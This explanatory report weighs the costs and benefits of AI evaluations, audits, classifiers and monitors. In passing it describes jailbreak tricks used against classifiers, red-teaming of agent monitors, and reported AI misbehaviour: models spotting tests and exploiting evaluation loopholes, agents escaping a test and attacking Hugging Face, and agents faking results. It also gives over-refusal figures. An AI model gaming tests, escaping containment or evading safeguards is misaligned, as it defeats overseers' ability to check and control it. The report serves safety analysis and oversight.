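# What AI safety measures cost, what they are worth, and how far software safeguards and evaluations can be relied on

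## What does it mean to weigh the costs and benefits of an AI safety measure?

An AI safety measure is anything that a developer, an outside evaluator or a government does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. These measures take money, staff time and computing power, and some hinder harmless use. Weighing a measure means estimating what it costs and how much harm it prevents, then comparing the two. Governments have long made such comparisons for roads and hospital buildings, and the vocabulary comes from that work. The benefits are harder to estimate for AI because the worst harms are rare, and the people who cause them on purpose change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

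### Evaluations, audits and software safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does when someone tries to make it misbehave. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release to find out whether the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests could not rule this out, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

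An imagined company can illustrate the other common measures. It sells a chatbot and an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The company screens requests to the chatbot with a classifier, a smaller program that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold. A user who asks how to culture a pathogen gets a refusal. The company also uses a monitor, a program that reads the agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm or stops the agent. The monitor halts the agent when it tries to copy a customer's password file to an outside server. Once a year the company pays an outside firm to inspect its systems and safety practices, which is called an independent audit. The auditors find that engineers had switched off the monitor for a large customer whose jobs it kept interrupting.

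The classifier and the monitor are software safeguards, which are programs or trained behaviours that prevent, block or flag harmful use or action. They act directly on the harm. When the classifier blocks the pathogen request, the user gets no answer without anyone at the company having to make a decision.

The benefit of an evaluation or an audit is the harm that people avoid by deciding differently because of it. If the companies in 2025 had read their results and released the models unchanged, the tests would have cost just as much and prevented no harm. Likewise, the audit prevents no harm until somebody turns the switched-off monitor back on. Tests can also add to public knowledge or discourage sloppy work, but those benefits also depend on decisions, which other people make later, so they are harder to trace.

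### Two methods of comparison

The standard British reference is the Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), a guide to appraising public spending and regulation. It offers two methods. Cost-benefit analysis values the main costs and benefits in money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Cost-effectiveness analysis values only the costs in money, which suits cases where the benefit has no sensible price or where all the options deliver the same thing.

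Which method applies to AI is an open question, because the UK government gives national security as an example of an effect that analysts generally cannot express in money, and this would include help with weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Suppose a developer has to choose between a classifier that costs $5 million a year and catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks, and one that costs $3 million a year and catches 800. The cheaper one catches more attacks per million dollars (about 267, against 180), while the more expensive one catches 100 more attacks for an extra $2 million. These figures help the developer compare the two classifiers, but someone still has to decide what stopping an attack is worth before the developer can judge whether either is worth buying.

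Both methods also need a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody adopted the measure. The Green Book calls this business as usual. For a new classifier, the baseline should be the current model with its refusal training and any account bans the company already enforces. A developer that instead compares against a model with no safeguards overstates the classifier's benefit, because it counts harm that the existing safeguards already prevent.

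The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The UK government tells its appraisers to count effects on businesses, households and charities across the country, as well as on their own organisation. A company doing its private accounts has no such duty. If an AI-assisted attack costs hospitals and their patients $2 billion and the developer pays $200 million in settlements, a safeguard against such attacks can lose the developer money even though its benefits to society far exceed its cost.

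### The formula, with numbers

Expected loss is the sum of every possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. With that, the calculation is short:

net benefit = expected loss without the measure − expected loss with it − cost of the measure

A 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss amounts to an expected loss of $20 million a year. A safeguard that prevents 40% of that expected loss is worth $8 million a year before costs. If it costs $5 million a year to run, the net benefit is $3 million a year. The remaining $12 million in expected annual loss is the residual risk. Appraisers hold a contingency against such risks and also correct their estimates for optimism.

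We can also calculate how effective the safeguard must be to justify its cost. At $5 million, it pays for itself if it prevents at least 25% of the expected loss. That 25% is the break-even value ("switching value" in the Green Book). It is often easier to judge whether a safeguard would prevent at least 25% of the loss than to estimate exactly how much it would prevent.

The UK government separates impact costs, which arise when a risk materialises, from the correction costs of putting things right and the prevention costs of making the event less likely or less harmful. The $2 billion loss should cover both impact and correction costs. The $5 million is a prevention cost, and it should include the computing bill and any losses from false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks by mistake.

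Estimates of this kind usually come with a central estimate, which the UK government defines as the most likely value, and a range from the lowest to the highest reasonable value. A cautious appraiser adds a P90 estimate. For a road, this is the cost that only one in ten comparable roads exceeds. These estimates work well enough for the cost of a safeguard. Say the central estimate for the example safeguard is $5 million a year, the range is $4 million to $9 million, and the P90 estimate is $8 million, the cost at which the safeguard breaks even.

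Central estimates and P90 values are badly misleading for the loss in the example. The loss is zero in 99 years out of 100, so the most likely value, which is the central estimate, is zero, and so is the P90 value. An appraiser who reported only those figures would conclude that there was nothing to protect against. The UK government cautions that P90 values and confidence intervals often fail to capture tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. For such risks the calculation has to rely on the expected value, which is $20 million a year in the example, even though the loss in any single year will never be that amount.

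The same numbers can be used to value an evaluation. Suppose the 1% is an average: one new model in four has a dangerous capability and carries a 4% yearly chance of the $2 billion loss, and the rest carry none. A developer that can't tell them apart puts the $5 million safeguard on every model and gains $3 million a year per model, as before. With a perfect evaluation, it puts the safeguard only on the dangerous models. For each of these, the safeguard prevents $32 million of expected loss a year for $5 million, a gain of $27 million, which averages $6.75 million across all models. The evaluation adds $3.75 million a year per model by saving the developer the expense of safeguarding harmless models.

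Now suppose the evaluation has a sensitivity of 50%, meaning that it flags only half of the dangerous models. The average gain drops to about $3.4 million. How much of this the evaluation adds depends heavily on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have protected everything, the evaluation adds less than $0.4 million a year, and a developer that pays more than this for it would do better to skip it and protect everything. If the developer would have protected nothing, the evaluation is worth the full $3.4 million.

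### Discounting

A safeguard costs money now and prevents losses over years, and appraisers give later sums less weight because people generally prefer benefits sooner. They first remove inflation, then divide a benefit that arrives in year *t* by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the discount rate. The February 2026 edition of the UK government's guide sets *r* at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. At 3.5%, a benefit of £1,000 in year 5 is worth £842 today. The rate for effects on life and health is lower, at 1.5%.

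*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (2026), explains the gap between those two rates. The 3.5% rate is the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. An extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise, so the rate for health leaves out the 2% and comes to 1.5%. Some health economists doubt that the comparison with money holds at all. Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, points out that people cannot trade or save health as they can cash.

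The headline figure has since changed. Freeman and Groom recommended 3% in June 2026, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with society's fortunes. Ministers adopted the 3%, as the University of York (2026) announced that November, and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The review also advised ending the separate health rate. Appraisers would instead convert each year's health effects into money, increasing the value of health by about 2% a year, and then discount them like everything else. This would give roughly the same result as before. Anyone using the 1.5% health rate in a new appraisal should first check that it still applies.

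Freeman and Groom also proposed a discount rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, a recommendation that matters more for AI. These projects guard against severe risks to the whole of society and pay off most when the economy is in acute decline. Examples include pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks. The Treasury would have to agree to each exception. A safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons looks like a fair candidate, but a filter against routine fraud does not, because its benefits are not concentrated in disasters.

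The choice of discount rate makes only a small difference in the example. Over ten years, benefits of $8 million a year come to $66.5 million at 3.5%, $68.2 million at 3% and $73.8 million at 1.5%. If the safeguard stops 20% of the loss instead of 40%, the total at 3.5% halves to about $33 million. The discount rate matters more when the benefit is decades away. At 3.5%, $1 in year 30 counts as 36 cents, compared with 64 cents at 1.5%.

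### Where the 40% comes from

The benefit in the example is the product of three inputs, so halving any one of them halves the answer. The 1% and the $2 billion are rough estimates that come from incident records, comparison with other disasters and expert judgement rather than from tests, and for a true catastrophe they may be little better than guesses. The 40% is a different quantity from a test score, though the two are easy to confuse because the 40% describes a particular piece of software and the developer will often have a test score for it.

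If the classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests in testing, it may still stop a much smaller share of attackers, because they can reword a refused request and try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the classifier stops about 77% of attackers who try five times, 40% of those who try 18 times and 8% of those who try 50 times. In the running example, if the expected loss falls in proportion to the share of attackers stopped, the safeguard is worth about $15 million a year when attackers try five times and about $1.5 million when they try 50 times. Independence is a crude assumption. These figures may be too low for clumsy attackers, who can fail 50 times for the same reason, and too high for skilled ones, who learn from each refusal. The test result also doesn't reflect that skilled attackers probably account for more than their share of the loss.

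Some test results are also less trustworthy than they used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This most affects evaluations, along with safeguards that consist of the model's own trained behaviour, such as refusal training. A separate classifier that only scores text is less affected.

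Experience with a safeguard won't settle the matter quickly either. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If the safeguard works as hoped and cuts the yearly chance to 0.6%, that rises to about 94%. Because a decade without a disaster is almost equally likely in both cases, it is very weak evidence about whether the safeguard did anything.

Anyone deciding whether to pay for an AI safety measure needs to ask what it costs, how wrong that figure is likely to be, and how well the measure works.

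## What do evaluations and independent audits cost?

The main costs of an evaluation are task design, human baselines, model inference, secure infrastructure, expert staff and the analysis of transcripts, which are the full records of what a model wrote and did. Several of these costs rise with each extra hour an agent works by itself, and agents can now work for much longer than before. METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* At that rate, the tasks become about 3.3 times longer each year.

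### The parts of the bill

A good evaluation task resembles the work the evaluator is worried about and can be scored without leaving the model a way to cheat. Business Standard reports that METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to complete its evaluations. Closing such loopholes takes time. Longer tasks cost more to design, partly because someone has to work through them to check that they can be solved.

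Evaluators can save money by using a task that people have already worked on. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 documented improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR therefore didn't have to commission a hard task or a long record of human performance on it.

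A human baseline measures how well or how quickly skilled people do the same task. METR still had to work out how much effort the volunteers had put in, so it interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR stresses that this number is very uncertain.

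Paying people to attempt the tasks would give better data, but the cost rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. An evaluator that paid three people $150 an hour each to attempt 50 tasks would spend $22,500 if each task took an hour, $360,000 if each took 16 hours, and $3.6 million if each took 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the evaluator made its tasks 3.3 times longer each year to keep up with the models, this cost would grow at the same rate.

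The cost of inference, which means running the model, can grow even faster. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads the record of the job so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for), the agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length of the job quadruples the reading. Bills usually grow more slowly than this because companies charge less for text that the model has recently read, and agents can shorten their own records.

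Agents that do research also need computers for their experiments. METR let each agent in the speedrun test spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. At that limit, testing six models would cost $60,000 with one run each and $300,000 with five. Skipping the repeats is risky because random noise can look like progress. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to have made progress, but METR checked carefully and found that their gains were noise.

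Secure infrastructure has to keep the agent inside the test and everyone else out. It may also have to keep the evaluator and the developer from seeing each other's secrets. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's API, the connection through which outside programs use a model, reveals its questions to the developer. The developer could train on them, and the evaluator would then have to write new ones. Developers could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but they almost never do. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" method, developed by Andrew Trask of the organisation OpenMined and colleagues, that is meant to protect both sides' secrets. Trask and colleagues tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so the trial gives little indication of what the method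 would cost for the largest models.

Weak security can also be expensive for evaluators. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys that March. An API key is a password that lets a program run up charges on an account. The thieves used the key for three weeks, and ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* puts the damage at $600,000, which is nearly $29,000 a day. METR failed to notice because its own experiments routinely use so many tokens.

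Staff costs are easier to estimate, at least roughly. METR's *Updates* include two projects in 2026 in which people tried to defeat the monitors developers run on their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each spent three weeks on OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, the staff time comes to $18,000 for the Anthropic project and $36,000 for the OpenAI one. These are among the cheapest useful results in the field, although the figures leave out computing, overheads and the time of the developers' own engineers.

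Larger teams cost far more. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). At the same rate, their time would have cost $264,000. Even a study that uses only public models can involve many people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributors and reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

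The last part, reading the transcripts, used to be a minor chore. It became a major expense when investigators examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million cache entries to deal with. No small team can read that much in a few days, so the investigators used AI agents to help, but these repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Experts still have to check the results, so automated reading saves less than it first appears to.

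### Six days and two months

METR reported in October 2026 that it had used about $400,000 of API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models, in six days of work on the Hugging Face incident. That would be about $300 per transcript if all the credits were spent on the 1,300 transcripts. METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million.

Spending $400,000 in six days is about $67,000 a day. At that rate, 60 days would cost $4 million, which leaves at least $6 million of the second figure unexplained.

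Salaries probably explain only a small part of the gap. Sixty days is about 340 working hours, or $51,000 per person at $150 an hour, so it would take more than 100 people for staff time alone to account for the gap. At double the hourly rate, it would still take nearly 60.

A more plausible explanation is that a rigorous investigation would involve different, more expensive work. In six days, investigators can do little more than establish what happened. To find out why, they have to recreate the conditions, change one thing at a time and rerun the agents often enough to separate a real effect from chance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, so even one faithful rerun could be expensive.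 There would also be more evidence to examine, since the investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

This is an inference from the size of the gap, and the $10 million is a forecast that nobody has yet checked against a finished investigation. Still, the forecast suggests that such investigations will have to be rare. According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 cases in which agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or faked their results. Investigating them all at $10 million each would cost $440 million. METR proposes that companies track all such incidents and investigate only the worst in depth.

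### Why falling prices have not made testing cheap

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an evaluation that needed $10,000 of inference one year could cost $1,000 to $2,000 the next, if the evaluator accepted the same level of performance.

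Safety evaluators usually want to know what the newest models can do at their best, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks at the frontier has been rising. The newest models often do better partly because they use more computing power on each question. Evaluators also replace tasks that have become too easy with longer ones. Falling AI prices mostly help people who repeat old tests, for instance to check whether a cheap new model has caught up with last year's best.

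Published prices can also leave out much of the spending. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The official run cost $300 a problem, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, enough to pay for more than 700 problems at the official price. Anyone budgeting for a similar project would also need to know how many other attempts were made.

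### What a spending limit does to a test

An evaluator that runs short of money will usually drop the most expensive tasks, which tend to be the hardest. A test might have ten tasks, each costing twice as much to run as the one before, from $10 for the easiest to $5,120 for the hardest, for a total of $10,230. An evaluator with half that amount can run every task except the hardest. With $1,270, about 12% of the total, it can run the seven easiest.

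Suppose an evaluator shortens a test of ten increasingly hard tasks to the first seven. A model that can do only those seven and a model that can do all ten would both score 100%. If the dangerous abilities begin at task eight, the evaluator can't tell which model needs a safeguard.

Removing tasks from a test can lose a developer far more money than it saves. In the running example, a test that missed half of the dangerous models reduced the developer's average gain from $6.75 million a year per model to about $3.4 million. If removing the last three tasks had that effect, the developer would save about $9,000 and lose more than $3 million a year.

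A spending limit on each run causes a different error. When an agent reaches the limit, the evaluator stops it and usually records a failure, although the agent might have succeeded with more money. The result shows only that the model failed within that budget, and an attacker with a larger budget could let it keep running.

The $10,000 limit in METR's speedrun test probably didn't distort the results much in this way. METR was estimating the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on a human produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, but not above it. The estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, well within the limit. The same limit could distort results more as models improve.

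### The price of an audit

An independent audit covers more than a model's abilities, and its price depends on how much the auditors check for themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they examine the company's systems, procedures and decisions more fully and accept fewer claims without checking. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

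Brundage and colleagues estimate that a first-level audit, which matches the best of current practice, costs about $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, costs $1 million or more. Audits at the third and fourth levels would cost several million dollars a year, but they are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues warn that these figures are very uncertain.

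The staff costs estimated earlier are a rough check on the lower figures. The estimate for METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic was $264,000 before computing and overheads, just below the range for the first level. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to a longer assessment, in which six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $600,000. The estimates for the first two levels therefore look reasonable, but a handful of projects priced at an assumed wage cannot confirm them.

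Some reviews are much cheaper but narrower in scope. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A review like this can find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but cannot establish whether the company described its own systems correctly.

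Keeping audit results current would also cost a developer more than the price of a single audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated checks in between. A developer that bought a first-level audit for each of four major releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

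If an audit is only as informative as the weak evaluation in the running example, a developer that would otherwise have safeguarded every model would gain less than $0.4 million a year per model from it, and could easily lose money even at first-level prices. Even a second-level audit would be affordable for a developer that would otherwise have safeguarded nothing.

### Who pays the evaluators

The simplest arrangement is for the audited company to pay. This puts the cost on the business that creates the risk, but it gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies could not seek out a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and call for urgent work on other ways to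 pay for audits.

METR relies on donations instead. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough for about seven investigations at $10 million each if it spent the money on nothing else. Governments also pay evaluators. The European Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

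METR does not accept payment from the companies for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, as METR's *Featured Research* page discloses. Six days of work can use $400,000 of credits, so free tokens are a considerable subsidy. If a company withdrew them, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere or run a smaller test.

Access matters even more, because no donor can buy it. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The report on the 11-week study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main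 conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them. Mother Jones reports that this frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. It gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company gave up the right to block METR's publications and may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

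OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Both companies still grant access voluntarily, which Mother Jones contrasts with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

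More money will not quickly produce more evaluators. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

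## What do classifiers and monitors cost to run?

A developer pays for an evaluation each time it tests a model, but it pays for a classifier or monitor on every request the model receives. Most of that money is spent checking harmless requests, because almost all requests are harmless.

### One request, step by step

One classifier reads a user's input before the chatbot answers, and another reads the answer. Both are language models, usually smaller than the one they guard, and every token they read takes computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 1,000 exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. The input includes the earlier conversation and any attached documents, so most of the computing power goes to reading text that the user sent before the latest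 question.

Checking the answer can also delay it. If the company holds back a 600-token answer until a classifier has checked all of it, and the model writes 60 tokens a second, the user waits ten seconds before seeing anything. If the company shows the answer as the model writes it, a slow classifier may flag harmful text after the user has seen it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) describes this as a weakness of separate guard models, although it proposes a competing method.

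Anthropic's solution was an output classifier that updates its score with every token and can stop an answer mid-sentence. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 answers to attacks and found that the text shown before the cut-off was harmful in only 117.

The pesticide question might also trigger a false refusal, because some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a widely used guard model, wrongly flagged 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A monitor that alerts staff instead of blocking the request avoids false refusals, but the company has to pay someone to review the alerts.

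A company can instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost no computation per request, but it could make the model worse at harmless tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. If the share of good answers fell by one percentage point on a service with 100 million requests a day, users would get a million more bad answers a day.

To measure how much safety training worsens a model's performance, a developer has to compare the same model before and after the training, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. Two papers offer thin evidence on this. Zhang and colleagues compared a small Google model with a version that other researchers had trained to refuse even in the middle of an answer. Refusals rose by at most half a percentage point on seven harmless benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether the answers got worse. Sharma and colleagues found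 that a model with the usual training in helpfulness and harmlessness made a worse classifier than the same model without it. Extra training in helpfulness alone also made it worse, so safety training may not be the cause. A separate classifier avoids any loss of performance from safety training because it leaves the guarded model unchanged.

### How Anthropic cut the computing bill

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model ignores its safety training. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. Their prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

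The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It raised the cost of inference by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Both figures are approximate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from token counts and list prices rather than actual spending. The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represent about 19 extra refusals, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. That figure also applies only to chemical weapons. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

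False refusals affect some users much more than others, and a chemistry student could reasonably conclude that the product doesn't work. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary chemistry questions that the model itself had been willing to answer, and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted to make the system cheaper to run and harder to beat. Attackers had learned to split a question into pieces hidden across a long document, or to have the model call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that sees only the answer is unlikely to spot either trick, so Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads the question and answer together. It worked better than the older pair of classifiers but took 50% more computation.

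They then put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The cheap check reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so the average cost per request is

cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check

In the first version of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, the lighter check used a third as much computation as the heavier one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the heavier check on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, the two checks together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Together with newer models and other savings, this cut computation 5.4-fold compared with the single classifier. A conference abstract of the paper presents this version as the finished system, so its figures differ from those in the full paper.

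The cheap check now accounted for about 77% of the running cost, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already calculates. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized open model. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. With the probe, the check adds almost nothing to the running cost, which then depends on the 5.5% of traffic that the check passes on.

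| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier and the probe together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

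The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would still add roughly 1% to the computation used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Opus 4.0 is one of the company's larger models, and the percentage would be higher for a smaller one, because the classifier uses the same amount of computation whichever model it guards.

A company that spends $100 million a year on inference would pay an extra $23.7 million a year at the 2025 rate of 23.7%, or $1 million at the 2026 rate of 1%. The safeguard in the running example prevented $8 million of expected loss a year. Before any other costs, the company would therefore have a net loss of almost $16 million a year at the 2025 rate and a net gain of $7 million at the 2026 rate.

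Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the 2025 design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison, which refused 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones did. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial that began in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic in the background. That figure includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%.

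### Is safety bought with refusals?

A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer, though many people assume it is. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes many harmless requests that look dangerous, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no linear relationship.

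Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and did slightly better on the toxic ones, giving harmful answers to 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both measures, refusing 40.7% of the harmless requests and giving harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, however. Without it, the correlation in the published results is about −0.4, a modest trade-off. Measurement error may also hide part of the relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models to judge the answers, and the two sets of ratings matched almost perfectly on refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmfulness (0.36). The audit also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, which may behave differently.

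Even if the correlation were exactly zero, a developer that made its classifier stricter by lowering the threshold would block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas compared different models, some of which are better than others at telling the two apart. A product that refuses more is therefore not necessarily safer than one that refuses less. Cunningham and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their final system had fewer serious vulnerabilities than the rebuilt 2025 design and also refused less.

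### 100,000 alarms for 90 real cases

When a monitor looks for something rare, even a low error rate can produce too many false alarms to review. For example, a service might receive 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

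If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts, weekends included. At an assumed $40 an hour, this costs about $49 million a year. Staff who see more than a thousand false alarms for each real one will probably also start to miss real ones.

Suppose the company adds a second automated check that reads only the flagged requests, catches 90% of the harmful ones among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day, staff would then receive 81 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all would take 36 hours of work, which five people could do. The second check adds little computation because it reads only one request in a thousand. Even if it cost 100 times as much per request as the original monitor, it would add about 10% to the computing bill.

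The drawback is nine more missed cases a day. The company could catch most of them by making the original monitor less strict about what it passes on, much as Anthropic's probe does.

| Set-up | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor alone | 90 | about 100,000 | about 3,300 hours |
| Original monitor, then second check | 81 | about 1,000 | 36 hours |
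| Monitor that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%, then second check | 89 | about 50,000 | about 1,700 hours |

The looser monitor catches eight more harmful requests a day but takes more than 1,600 extra hours of review, or about 200 hours for each additional request caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It clearly wouldn't be for spam, but it might easily be for help with a biological weapon.

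These figures assume that the monitor and the second check wrongly flag harmless requests independently of each other. If both tend to flag requests containing the word "toxin", the second check might wrongly flag 20% of what it receives instead of 1%, and review time would rise from 36 hours to almost 670.

A company can avoid review by blocking every request its monitor flags. With the original monitor alone, it would refuse about 100,000 harmless users a day. If each refusal lost the company 10 cents of business, that would cost about $3.7 million a year, far less than the $49 million for reviewers. The company's accounts would not include the users' own losses from being refused.

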